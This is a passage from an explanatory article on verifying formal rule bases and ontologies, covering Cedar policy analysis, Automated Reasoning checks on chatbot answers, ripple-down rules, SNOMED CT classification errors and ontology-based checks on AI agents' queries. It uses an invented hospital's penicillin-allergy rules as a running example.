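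A description that is too narrow is more dangerous, because the solver will miss real violations. According to Cedar's documentation, the analysis covers all requests and data that conform to the schema, which lists the kinds of users, actions and resources. If the schema changes, an old proof may no longer hold. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a policy that lets some users perform two actions, "write" and "triage", on a code repository. Splitting it into one policy per action makes no difference until someone adds a new action under "write" in the schema. The original policy then covers the new action, but the split ones don't.

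Even with the right schema, a request may contain false information. AWS's bulk-discount policy for agents checks the customer's tier and the number of items. The tier comes from a login token, which the language model can't alter, but the model supplies the number. A solver can prove that the policy never permits a discount on a request for fewer than 50 items. But if the model enters 50 for an order of five, the policy permits the discount, and somebody has to catch the error elsewhere, for example in the software that applies the discount.

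### Cedar's analysis in use

AWS now runs such checks automatically. When someone describes a rule for an AI agent in plain English, a language model writes it in Cedar, and the service checks whether the result is too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, when someone creates or edits a policy directly, the service analyses it together with all existing policies. In strict mode, it rejects the policy if the analysis finds a problem.

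Torlak verified five analyses for AWS. They check whether a policy set denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one set allows everything another allows, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets have no allowed request in common. With the translation already proved correct, writing and proving the analyses took one working day. In tests on eight published example applications, the solver typically finished each check in under 40 milliseconds. The analyses found possible mistakes in three of the applications, such as a rule that had no effect because another already covered it.

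None of these checks is specific to a particular company's needs, but an owner can turn many requirements into one of the five questions by writing them as policies. To prove that no agent can issue a refund above $1,000, the owner writes a second policy that permits every request except those refunds. The third analysis then determines whether the second policy allows everything the real one does. If it doesn't, the solver returns an example of a refund above $1,000 that the real policy allows.

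The method is practical at a very large scale. Customers and services call Zelkova, AWS's tool for its older access-policy language, a billion times a day. Torlak describes Zelkova as sound but not complete, which means that a requirement holds whenever the tool reports that it does, but a reported violation may be a false alarm. The Cedar analyses can't raise false alarms, provided the solver is correct.

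### From policy documents to logic

Many organisations write their rules only in ordinary prose, such as a refund policy on a website. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) presents Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a service that turns such a document into logical rules and uses them to check a chatbot's answers. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives newer results.

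The service first uses a language model to turn the policy document into variables and rules, which the owner can inspect and correct. Later, when a chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the question and answer into premises and a claim. A solver checks whether the translations agree and whether the rules and premises entail the claim. It first looks for premises that contradict the rules and reports these as "impossible", because a contradiction would entail any claim and let any answer pass.

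In one example, a senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether she can visit a park in the low season, when admission costs $37.50, and it answers that she can't afford to. With the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax, she would pay $35.75, which is more than she has. But the park also sells credits for 60 cents, each worth a dollar of admission. Using credits limits her discount to 25%, which raises the price before tax to about $38.13. If she pays $15 of that with credits, she spends $9 on the credits and about $23.13 in cash, or $35.34 in total with tax, which she can afford. The solver found both possibilities, so the service did not approve the chatbot's answer. Two language models that read the same policy, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, wrongly accepted the answer.

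An and colleagues tested the service three times on each of 563 answers to questions about public documents. They created most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition. Nobody corrected the machine-written rules before the tests.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 |
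| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 366 | 30 |
| One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 |
| LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic | 75 | 1 |

Amazon advertises soundness above 99%. This figure, 99.4%, is the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a service that rejected every answer would score 100%. The service rejected 98% of wrong answers, but also 85% of correct ones. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 were wrong, or 5.6%, so "99% soundness" does not mean that 99 out of 100 approved answers are right. Sonnet 4.5 did only slightly worse on that measure, at 7.3%, and approved more than three times as many correct answers. The solver's main benefit here was therefore caution, which may suit a bank that can pass rejected answers to its staff.

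The remaining errors come largely from translation, since the solver handles the logic reliably. In a case study, An and colleagues formalised Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first says passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, then lists exceptions, such as being denied boarding, in another section. The language model turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions, so the service reported a correct answer about denied boarding as impossible and named the two conflicting rules. Other problems were in the policy itself, which says passengers may get a refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't make clear whether those who travelled anyway can claim it.

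Several hours of human correction reduced wrong approvals on 62 test answers from two to none and raised approvals of correct answers from 11 of 44 to 20. The editors ran some of the tests while making corrections, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions. Larger documents are harder to correct by hand. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, and few owners would read them all with equal care. To help, the service displays rules in structured English and generates test scenarios for an expert to judge.

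Having three models translate each answer doesn't protect against a mistake in the rules, because all three translations rely on the same rules. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) similarly criticizes most automated methods for translating law, which check that the result is well formed, consistent and executable, and so treat a legal question as a technical one. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which applies a similar method to computer programs, avoids calling its results end-to-end verification, because nobody has proved all the translations correct.

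### Test cases

Testing requires less of the owner than proof does. A test case consists of some facts, a question and the expected answer. The hospital could have one test case in which the system should block an order for item 17, a pack of amoxicillin, for an allergic patient, and another in which it should fill an order for item 30, a pack of erythromycin, for the same patient. Ontology builders similarly use competency questions, which an ontology should be able to answer correctly.

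Paschke recommends writing tests in the same language as the rules, so that people can store and share the two together. A company that receives rules from a partner can run the attached tests to check whether its software interprets the rules the same way. Whenever someone finds a fault, the engineers add a test that exposes it and revise the rules until all the tests, old and new, pass. The person writing the tests needs to know what the answers should be, but not how the rules work.

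Paschke concedes that tests can't exclude every unintended result, since a rule base may apply to infinitely many situations, but argues that a much smaller set of tests is usually enough if it exercises every rule. The hospital's two tests do well against the six changes. The amoxicillin test fails after changes 4 and 6, the erythromycin test fails after change 3, and change 2 produces a contradiction as soon as a tester enters the amoxicillin order. But the tests do well because the changes concern the same two drugs. If someone added "Azithromycin is a penicillin", both tests would pass, and patients allergic to penicillin could no longer get azithromycin.

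### Ripple-down rules

A method called ripple-down rules collects test cases as a by-product of maintaining the rule base. Paul Compton, an Australian computer scientist, and colleagues developed it for medical expert systems. It is based on the observation that experts find it hard to state general rules but are good at explaining why one case differs from another.

The rules form a tree, in which each branch is an exception to the rule above it. In the original version, each case gets the conclusion of the last rule that applies to it. When an expert disagrees with a conclusion, the procedure is:

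1. The expert enters the right conclusion for the case.
2. The program shows how this case differs from the stored case that prompted the rule now giving the wrong conclusion.
3. The expert picks one or more of these differences as the conditions of a new rule, and the program attaches it as an exception.
4. The program stores the new case along with the new rule.

The original version of ripple down rules gave one conclusion for each case. *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, by Preston, Compton and colleagues, presents a tool for a later version that can give several. A new rule in this version may affect many stored cases, so the tool shows the expert any case whose conclusions would change. The expert then adds conditions to the rule until it changes the conclusions for only the right cases.

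Suppose the invented hospital used this method for its blocking rule and had stored two cases. A third patient, Ben, now needs amoxicillin.

| Patient | Relevant facts | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anna (stored) | Penicillin allergy on record, ear infection | Block amoxicillin |
| Carla (stored) | Penicillin allergy on record, pneumonia, severe reaction in the past | Block amoxicillin and call the allergist |
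| Ben (new) | Penicillin allergy on record, pneumonia, recent allergy test negative | Allow amoxicillin |

The system blocks Ben's order, and the pharmacist disagrees. The program lists two differences between Ben and Anna, whose case prompted the blocking rule: Ben has pneumonia and a negative allergy test. If the pharmacist picked pneumonia, the new rule would also allow amoxicillin for Carla. The program would show her Carla's case before accepting the rule, so she wouldn't have to remember Carla or read the other rules. She could then choose the negative test instead.

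Ripple-down rules made maintenance much faster in an early laboratory system for interpreting thyroid tests. The original system had grown to about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and become difficult to maintain. The rebuilt version needed about 550 simpler rules, and experts could add about ten rules an hour, up from about two a day. These figures measure speed rather than accuracy. Compton and colleagues later applied the method to chemical pathology at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney.

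*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) draws on several years of activity logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells software of this kind. Experts were still adding knowledge to their rule bases years after they started. This counts in the method's favour, since busy people kept using it, but it also means that new cases kept exposing gaps, however many cases the system had already stored.

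The program stores a case only when an expert corrects the system, so it has no record of decisions that have always been right. The hospital has always filled erythromycin orders correctly, so it would have no stored erythromycin case. If someone added "Every drug is a penicillin", none of the stored decisions would change, and checking them would not reveal the error. To detect such changes, the hospital would have to store some routine orders as well. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* explores another safeguard, a warning when a new case lies outside the system's competence, so that an expert can check the answer.

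Stored decisions can also go out of date. If a new guideline replaces "block" with "warn", the pharmacist has to review every stored case in which the system blocked a penicillin.

### What each method establishes

An example from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows the difference between a proof and a set of test cases. A photo-sharing site lets people see their own photos and anyone's public ones. A developer splits the policy into three rules: owners may see their photos, everyone may see image files, and nobody may see private files. Suppose a tester checks that an owner and a stranger can each open the owner's public photo, and that a stranger can't open a private one. All three tests pass. But the last rule also locks owners out of their private photos, a case none of the tests covers. A solver asked to prove that owners can always see their photos would return a private photo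 as a counterexample.

A passed test shows only that the system gave the right answer in that case. A tester can generalise if she draws the cases at random from real orders. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n random orders is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 orders without an error, she can be 95% confident that the system gets fewer than about one order in 1,000 wrong. In a hospital with 100,000 such orders a year, that could still mean 100 mistakes. The calculation doesn't work for the cases in a ripple-down system, which are ones that once went wrong, or for orders chosen by an attacker, because neither is a random sample.

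A proof covers even the rarest order, but only for the stated requirement and within the model. A test can run the real ordering system, with its current drug codes and any software bugs. It can therefore expose the new amoxicillin code, which all three of the hospital's proofs miss.

The methods also require different skills. A pharmacist who couldn't write a correct general requirement may still know at once that Carla must not have amoxicillin. The hospital can use that judgment to improve its requirements by showing her the solver's counterexamples. If she agrees that the system handled the order wrongly, the hospital stores the order as a new case. If she thinks the system was right, somebody has to correct the requirement.

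## Intended meaning: what logical checks cannot confirm

When the pharmacist looks at a solver's counterexample and decides that Carla must not have amoxicillin, she relies on knowing what amoxicillin is, which none of the hospital's five lines contains. The reasoner uses "Amoxicillin" only as a label for some set of things. A rule base can therefore be consistent and pass every proof but still be about the wrong drugs.

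### Intended models

Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, gives an exact account of how an ontology relates to what its authors mean. The meaning of a name can't simply be the set of things it applies to, because the pharmacy's stock of penicillin changes with every delivery while the meaning of "penicillin" stays the same. Guarino instead treats the meaning as a function that gives, for every possible state of the world, the set of things the name applies to in that state. If D is the collection of things under discussion and W the collection of possible states, the meaning of a class name is a function

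ρ : W → 2ᴰ

where 2ᴰ is the collection of all subsets of D. For a relation name such as orderedFor, the function gives sets of pairs instead.

An intended model is an interpretation that matches these meanings in some possible state. In an intended model of the hospital's ontology, the set for "Penicillin" contains the penicillin packs, the set for "Food" contains the food, and so on for every name. The axioms usually allow other models too. For example, all four of the hospital's axioms are also true in a model where "Amoxicillin" stands for bandages, "Penicillin" for dressings, "Drug" for everything in the storeroom and "Food" for nothing.

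By Guarino's standard, an ontology should allow every intended model and as few others as possible. Deleting "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" (change 4) keeps all the intended models but allows more unintended ones. Adding "Every drug is a penicillin" (change 3) rules out every intended model in which the pharmacy stocks erythromycin. A reasoner can't detect either fault by itself because it has no list of intended models to compare with.

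More axioms bring the two sets of models closer together, but they take work to write and can slow the reasoner. Guarino suggests keeping a detailed ontology for reference and running the system on a coarser one, which people can share if they already agree on what the names mean. The hospital's five lines are coarse, and they work because the staff who enter orders and allergies use "penicillin" the same way as the person who wrote the rule.

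Even an ontology that allowed exactly the intended models would not fully capture what its authors meant, because a model doesn't record which state of the world it describes. If the top shelf happens to hold all the penicillins and nothing else, "penicillin" and "item on the top shelf" apply to the same packs, though they mean different things. Guarino concludes that a set of intended models rules out some absurd readings of the names but does not describe what they mean.

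### Swapping two names

Suppose someone at the hospital swaps the words "penicillin" and "erythromycin" wherever they occur, including in the name of the allergy. The five lines become:

- Amoxicillin is an erythromycin.
- Erythromycins are drugs.
- Penicillin is a drug.
- Nothing is both a food and a drug.
- If a patient is allergic to erythromycin and the ordered item is an erythromycin, block the order.

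The system now gives amoxicillin to patients with a penicillin allergy, because no rule mentions that allergy any more. It also refuses amoxicillin to patients who are allergic only to erythromycin and could safely take it. Yet the new lines are consistent exactly when the old ones were, as a short argument shows:

1. Take any model of the original lines. It gives one set of things to "Penicillin" and another to "Erythromycin".
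2. Build a new interpretation of the same things in which these two names trade sets. The names of the two allergies trade sets too.
3. Each swapped line now makes the same claim about the same sets as the original line did. For example, "Amoxicillin is an erythromycin" is true in the new interpretation because "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" was true in the old one. The new interpretation is therefore a model of the swapped lines.
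4. The same procedure turns any model of the swapped lines back into a model of the original.

The same argument applies to coherence, since a class that could have members before the swap can still have them under its new name. The swapped lines entail exactly what the original lines did, with the two words exchanged.

Comparing the new version with the old one exposes the swap, because the conclusion "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" has disappeared. Trying to prove the requirement that the system block amoxicillin for patients with a penicillin allergy also exposes it, because the proof fails. But if the same search-and-replace also runs over the requirements file, every proof succeeds again. A reviewer who has only the new files, as when a hospital buys its rules from a supplier, then cannot find the fault with logical checks.

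The swap is harmless if the patient charts and item records also exchange the two words. The system then blocks the same packs for the same patients as before, and the names mislead only the people who read them. If someone swaps the codes only in the data, patients get the wrong drugs although no rule has changed. Whether a swap is dangerous depends on which physical packs carry which code, and no axiom can determine that. Recording amoxicillin under a new code (change 5) causes harm in the same way, because the name in the axiom no longer matches the label on the packs.

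Adding more knowledge about penicillins doesn't remove the problem. The hospital could state that every penicillin molecule contains a beta-lactam ring, which erythromycin lacks, but someone could also swap or misunderstand the name "beta-lactam ring".

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about language in general, known as the model-theoretic argument. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" so that, in the actual world, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, but the sentence is true in exactly the same possible worlds as before. Putnam inferred that the truth of our sentences cannot by itself determine what our words refer to. The main reply is that use and causes help to determine it, since people learned the word "cat" in the presence of cats, and cats prompt them to use it. Putnam objected that this reply only adds more sentences,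 which can be reinterpreted in the same way. David Lewis answered that the causal link itself has to exist, whether or not anyone has a theory about it.

Philosophers still disagree about how far this reply succeeds, but a hospital can act on it. A pharmacist can scan the code on a pack of amoxicillin and see whether the system classifies it as a penicillin. The manufacturer printed that code on boxes it had filled with amoxicillin, so the scan tests the link between the system's terms and the actual drug, which reasoning about the five lines cannot test.

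### Consistent errors in SNOMED CT

Large ontologies such as SNOMED CT contain many wrong classifications that no consistency check would find. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, note that SNOMED CT's developers used a variant of the simple logic EL, which cannot state that two classes have no members in common. Every ontology in this language is consistent and coherent, because a single thing that belongs to every class and stands in every relation to itself would make all the axioms true.

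The January 2005 release of SNOMED CT entailed that the amputation of a finger is an amputation of the hand. At the time, the terminology used three classes for each body part: the entire hand, its parts, and "hand structure", which covers both. In simplified form, the derivation runs:

1. The amputation of a finger is an amputation whose site is a finger structure.
2. Every finger structure is a part of the hand.
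3. Every part of the hand is a hand structure.
4. An amputation whose site is a hand structure is an amputation of the hand.

The same four steps, with "injury" in place of "amputation", prove that an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand, which is correct. The two derivations have the same logical form, so only someone who knows what an amputation is can tell that one conclusion is wrong. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn point out that defining amputations by the entire finger and the entire hand would avoid the error.

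Once a person has noticed such a mistake, logic is very useful for finding the axioms responsible. SNOMED CT had 379,704 axioms in that release, and a program that removed them one at a time had not finished after 24 hours. A faster method, which discards half of the axioms at a time where it can, took 26 minutes. When Baader and Suntisrivaraporn first extracted the 57 axioms that could be relevant to finger amputations, the same method took half a second. Noticing a mistake is harder to speed up, because the release implied more than five million subclass relations.

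Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011), in *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, examined the part of SNOMED CT that covers common entries in patients' problem lists, to see whether two applications could rely on it. They found diabetes classified as a disease of the abdomen and the arteries of the foot placed in the abdomen. Myocardial infarction (heart attack) was missing from ischaemic heart disease, the group of conditions in which the heart gets too little blood. Most of the problems came from systematic patterns rather than isolated slips. To confirm a suspected cause, they changed it, reran the reasoner, and checked that the unwanted classification was gone and no other classifications had changed.

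They describe the study as preliminary and admit that specialists may not agree on every point. They also consider the objection that doctors would ignore a strange classification several levels above the diagnosis they entered. They reply that software can't ignore it. A program that searches for abdominal diseases will return patients with diabetes because the hierarchy classifies diabetes as an abdominal disease.

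In *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2024) examined such searches in the records of about seven million American patients. They collected errors that medical or terminology experts had confirmed in earlier studies and that remained in the September 2023 edition: 407 missing subclass links and 48 wrong ones. The errors came from samples of suspicious cases, so these counts are not an estimate of the total.

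A search for a diagnosis also returns patients with any of its subclasses, so a missing link can leave out patients who belong in the results and a wrong link can add patients who don't. For instance, an older edition lacked the link from inflammation of the anterior tibial vein to inflammation of the tibial vein, so a search for the general condition could miss patients recorded under the specific one. Hao and colleagues found that both kinds of error had statistically significant effects. This is less informative than it sounds, because by their definitions a missing link can never improve a search's coverage. Their measure of how many patients each error affects is more useful, because maintainers can use it to decide what to repair first.

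### The meanings of "abdomen"

Some of these cases are hard to call errors until people agree on what a word means. *What is the abdomen?* (Brown, Gao and Clunie, 2021) lists seven things that "abdomen" can refer to, including a cavity, the organs inside it, and a whole segment of the trunk. Published vocabularies differ on whether the abdomen includes the pelvis. Terminologia Anatomica, the standard list of anatomical names, excludes the pelvis, while the Foundational Model of Anatomy includes it. The anatomy ontology Uberon gives "abdominopelvic region" as a synonym for "abdomen" but defines the abdomen as lying between the thorax and the pelvis.

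A classification can also be anatomically correct but wrong for doctors. The Foundational Model of Anatomy counts the lumbar vertebrae as part of the abdomen's rear wall. Brown and colleagues accept that this may be technically correct, but note that doctors would not call a disorder of those vertebrae abdominal. SNOMED CT's editors have sometimes departed from strict anatomy to suit doctors. According to SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model*, they classified the tissue around the kidney as a "kidney structure", although it isn't part of the kidney, so that an abscess there would count as a kidney abscess. The guide acknowledges that this policy made the modelling less uniform and more arbitrary.

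These differences matter when two systems exchange data. Guarino shows that two ontologies can have models in common even when their intended models do not overlap. If one hospital's "abdomen" includes the pelvis and another's does not, a reasoner may find no contradiction between their ontologies, but a merged search for abdominal abscesses will mix two different groups of patients.

### Checking an AI agent's queries against an ontology

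Developers now use ontologies to check the work of AI agents, so the limits of structural checks can be measured. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) studies agents that answer questions from a knowledge graph. The agent translates each question into SPARQL, a query language for such graphs, runs the query and reports the result. A program then checks the query and the data it matched against an ontology. If it finds a conflict, it flags the answer and the agent tries again.

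In their Dublin example, the check flags an agent's query for the city's birth date, because under the ontology's axioms only people have birth dates and no city is a person. It also flags a correct query for Dublin's population if the ontology's developers forgot to declare "population". If the question is who founded Dublin, the check accepts a query for everyone born there, even though it returns the wrong answer, because the types fit: people have birthplaces, and Dublin is a place.

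The main experiment used UniProt, a public database of proteins. It compared ontologies from three sources:

- The curated ontology is the one that UniProt's own experts publish.
- The data-derived ontology is a summary of the patterns that occur at least five times in the data.
- The language-model ontologies are by Claude Opus 5.5, which worked from the same summary and some sample entries. The model wrote three versions with the real names and three with masked names, so that it could not rely on remembering UniProt.

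Seven language models each answered 210 test questions three times. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that the program could check. Because few answers were wrong, Orzechowski and colleagues also added faults to correct queries and measured how many were caught with each ontology. They chose the main comparisons in advance. The table gives percentages.

| Source of the check | Wrong agent answers caught | Correct agent answers flagged | Planted faults caught | Correct queries flagged |
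|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9 | 16.8 | 60.1 | 15.0 |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2 | 3.5 | 75.6 | 9.7 |
| Language model, real names (three versions) | 6.7 to 43.4 | 3.2 to 24.3 | 54.5 to 69.6 | 1.2 to 29.4 |
| Language model, masked names (three versions) | 5.0 | 1.8 | 55.2 to 56.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Curated and data-derived together | 19.5 | 17.8 | 80.0 | 23.6 |
| No ontology: flag any query with an empty result | 2.5 | 0.1 | 79.2 | 0.0 |

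Most of the planted faults made the query return nothing, which anyone can notice without an ontology. Real wrong answers (last row) usually looked plausible, and the ontologies caught far fewer of them. When the curated ontology flagged an agent's answer, the answer was wrong 17.1% of the time. Flagging answers at random would have been right 15.5% of the time, and the difference is within the margin of error.

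Many false alarms came from gaps in the curated ontology. Two annotators examined 32 of them and agreed that 17 arose because the query used a term that the ontology didn't declare. They traced another 11 to the program treating missing information as a violation. The ontology also declared that one property takes decimal numbers, although all 139 values recorded in its own data were whole numbers.

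The data-derived ontology had two advantages in this comparison. It came from the same data that the checks ran on, so it rarely flagged normal data, and the researchers used its patterns to create many of the planted faults. Still, the ontologies written from masked names raised even fewer false alarms on correct queries and cost less than a dollar each.

The results for each type of planted fault are the most relevant to intended meaning. The table shows the percentage of faults caught for each ontology, with the average of three for the masked ones.

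| Planted fault | Number | Curated | Data-derived | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented name that the data doesn't contain | 2,986 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| A class, property or item of a different type | 6,413 | 55.3 | 78.4 | 49.9 |
| Another item of the same type | 1,554 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| A change of meaning | 245 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A change of meaning kept the form of the query but altered what it computed, for example by returning the lowest value instead of the highest, or by counting each item once instead of every time it appeared. The curated, data-derived and masked ontologies flagged none of the 245 queries changed in this way. One of the ontologies Claude wrote with real names flagged 25.7% of them, but it also flagged 29.4% of correct queries, so this result is no evidence that it could detect the fault.

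The zeros are expected, because a query for the highest value and a query for the lowest use the same names in the same places, so an ontology that permits one permits the other. Only the question shows which one the user wanted. A language-model judge given the question, the query and its results caught all 41 changes of meaning that it judged. It did not judge the other 204, because they had no question in words. By the 3/n rule for random samples, a judge that misses up to about 7% of such faults could still catch all 41.

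The judge did worse on the agents' real answers. It caught 40.3% of the wrong ones, more than twice as many as the curated ontology, and flagged 16.2% of the correct ones, about as many as the ontology did. But when agents retried after the judge's flags, they fixed 40 wrong answers and made 83 correct ones wrong. When they retried after the ontology's flags, they fixed 28 and made 5 wrong. A developer might therefore use the judge to alert a person rather than to trigger automatic corrections.

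Orzechowski and colleagues planted all these faults in queries, not in the ontologies, so their rates don't show how often a reviewer would catch a harmful edit to an ontology. But the reason for the zeros also applies to ontologies and rule bases. If a hospital's dose rule blocks orders below the maximum dose when its author meant to block orders above it, the rule is as well formed as the correct one, so the reviewer needs some statement of what the author wanted.

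### Competency questions

The traditional way to supply such a statement is to write competency questions before building the ontology. The invented hospital could ask, "Which drugs does the system block for a patient with a penicillin allergy?" and have a pharmacist read the answer. Under the original rules, the answer is amoxicillin. Adding "Every drug is a penicillin" puts erythromycin on the list too. Deleting "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" leaves the list empty, as does swapping "penicillin" and "erythromycin". The pharmacist would notice each of these changes, even if somebody had also swapped the terms in the written requirements, because her knowledge of drugs doesn't come from the hospital's files.

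She would not notice the new amoxicillin code if the list showed only names, because the answer would still be "amoxicillin". She would need to see the codes on the current packs. The choice of questions matters as much as the reader, since this question would not reveal that amoxicillin had been reclassified as a food.

A weaker version of the method checks only whether the ontology has the vocabulary to answer a question. In *OntoExtend*, Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2026) used it to evaluate a system in which a language model extends an existing ontology to answer new competency questions. They removed classes and properties from two ontologies, one from a European project on the circular economy and one from the manufacturer Bosch. Then they wrote 39 questions about the missing material and had two models, o1-preview and GPT-5, fill the gaps.

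Two ontology engineers independently checked each result by trying to write a query that would answer the question, and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that both models had correctly modelled all 39 questions. Six other raters, three for each ontology, then scored the same additions from 1 to 5. A score of 3 for correctness meant an addition was well formed but had the wrong meaning, and a 4 meant it was correct but did not fully meet the intent of the question.

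| Ontology | Model | Average correctness | Average completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | o1-preview | 4.91 | 4.56 |
| Bosch | GPT-5 | 4.96 | 4.54 |
| European project | o1-preview | 3.69 | 3.11 |
| European project | GPT-5 | 3.66 | 2.94 |

For the European project, a completeness score of about 3 meant that an engineer would have to revise 11% to 25% of the addition. The raters found that GPT-5 had often added wrong restrictions, such as an "only" where it did not belong, and that o1-preview had attached some properties to the wrong classes. A query can retrieve an answer despite such mistakes, which is how all 39 questions could pass.

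Lippolis and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the competency questions. Domain experts and engineers wrote the Bosch questions together and settled most of the design in advance, whereas the European questions left many choices open. This may well explain why raters wanted a different structure. It explains wrong restrictions less convincingly, but it does suggest that reviewers have little to check against when a competency question is vague.

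### Comparing axioms with written definitions

Many ontologies also contain definitions in ordinary language, and a reviewer can compare these with the axioms. Choi, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *VSPO*, give an example based on a teaching ontology of African wildlife. According to its written definition, herbivores are the animals that eat only plants or parts of plants. The researchers deliberately altered the axiom so that it combined the two conditions with "and":

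Herbivore ≡ ∀eats.Plant ⊓ ∀eats.(∃partOf.Plant)

The sign ≡ means that the two sides have the same members, and ∃ means "some". Under this axiom, everything a herbivore eats must be both a plant and a part of a plant. An antelope that eats leaves no longer qualifies as a herbivore unless each leaf also counts as a plant. The axiom is consistent, and a reasoner has no access to the definition of "herbivore" that the axiom contradicts.

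Replacing "and" with "or" is not quite enough to repair it. The axiom would then cover animals that eat only whole plants and animals that eat only parts of plants, but not an animal that eats whole seedlings one day and fallen fruit the next. The "or" has to go inside a single "only":

Herbivore ≡ ∀eats.(Plant ⊔ ∃partOf.Plant)

Even this version classifies anything that eats nothing, such as a stone, as a herbivore, so the axiom should also require a herbivore to be an animal. A definition that looks simple in English can involve several decisions like this.

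Choi and colleagues trained a language model to write competency questions that would expose such mismatches. They took 1,563 classes and properties from six ontologies and had GPT-4.1 write a definition for each from its axioms. For about half of them, a program then created a mismatch by removing an axiom, leaving one out of the definition, or swapping "and" with "or", or "some" with "only". GPT-4.1 also wrote reference questions about the affected axiom. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters on 1,368 of the cases and kept the other 195 for testing.

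In the tests, 75.0% of the trained model's questions closely resembled a reference question, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4.1 without extra training. The trained model's questions matched 62.2% of the reference questions, and GPT-4.1's matched 34.0%. A program matched questions by converting each one into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists were. These figures therefore measure how well the model imitated the reference questions, on which it had trained, and not how many faults its questions would find.

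In the herbivore example, Choi and colleagues count one of the trained model's questions as a success, even though a reasoner's answer to it would not expose the fault. The question is whether every herbivore eats only things that are plants or parts of plants. The correct axiom entails a yes, and so does the faulty one, since anything that is both a plant and a part of a plant is also one or the other. They count GPT-4.1 as having failed. Its question was whether an animal that eats only parts of plants can be classified as a herbivore. If this means "Does eating only parts of plants make an animal a herbivore?", the correct axiom entails a yes for every such animal and the faulty one does not. An engineer who reads the trained model's question next to the axiom might still spot the misplaced "and", and Choi and colleagues do expect a person to review the questions.

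The method also depends on good definitions. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that definitions in real ontologies are often sparse or ambiguous, unlike the ones GPT-4.1 wrote for them. Brown and colleagues say that SNOMED CT rarely has definitions at all. Where definitions exist, a mismatch shows that there is an error but not where it is. In Uberon's entry for the abdomen, for example, the error could be in the synonym or in the definition.

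### Expert review and outside sources

Experts can't read five million conclusions, so a review has to start where errors are likely or would be serious. Rector and colleagues recommend starting with clinically important diagnoses and reading the hierarchy that the reasoner derives from the axioms, since an error such as placing diabetes in the abdomen may be visible only there. They advise checking the classes above a diagnosis before those below it, because there are far fewer above. At the invented hospital, a pharmacist checking the classes above "amoxicillin" would read only two names, "penicillin" and "drug".

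When reviewers find an error, they should trace it to its cause and look for other errors with the same cause. For example, an error in the concept for amputation of a finger would lead them to a similar one for amputation of a toe. They should also save each error as a test case. The study of problem lists took less than three person-months with poorly integrated tools. Rector and colleagues estimated that a small team could thoroughly check the part of SNOMED CT it covered in under two years.

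Brown and colleagues followed a similar cycle when they revised SNOMED CT's anatomy of the trunk. They compared each class with anatomy references, corrected it, ran the reasoner again, and looked at which disorders and procedures it had reclassified. This last step is a good test of meaning, because a doctor who has no opinion about the formal boundary of the abdomen may see immediately that a spinal operation doesn't belong among abdominal operations.

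An ontology can also become outdated without being edited, as usage and knowledge in its field change. *Continuous Ontology Assurance through External Resources* (Lämmel, 2026) proposes repeatedly comparing an ontology with outside sources. Each comparison reports whether the source supports or challenges an axiom, and a challenge becomes a task for a person or an AI agent. In a trial, a language model compared entries in an ontology of software languages with Wikipedia. The comparison supported the statement that the programming language Java has exceptions, a way of handling errors, but challenged one about Java's support for ad hoc polymorphism. Java has some forms of that feature and lacks others, so an engineer could dismiss the challenge or use it to draw a finer distinction.

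Another comparison checked part of the ontology against a standard guide to software engineering. The guide supported more than two-thirds of the subclass relations, and the language model flagged the rest, in at least one case only because the guide did not list the activity. A simple check against a ranking of popular programming languages also wrongly reported C++ as missing because the ontology calls it "Cpp". Lämmel doesn't report how many real errors the method found or missed, so its value for detecting harmful changes is still uncertain.

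The invented hospital could use a national drug reference as an outside source. Comparing the hospital's drug classes with the reference every night would expose the swap of "penicillin" and "erythromycin", even after a search-and-replace through all the hospital's own files, because the reference has a different publisher. It would also expose the deletion of "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" and the addition of "Every drug is a penicillin". It would reveal the new amoxicillin code only if the reference listed the codes printed on the packs and the hospital compared those too.

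## Harm: what a change does in use

A change is harmful if the people it affects fare worse than they would have without it, whether or not anyone intended that. An edit to the invented hospital's rule base can harm patients even if every line of the rule base agrees with a national drug reference.

| | Harmful | Harmless or helpful |
|---|---|---|
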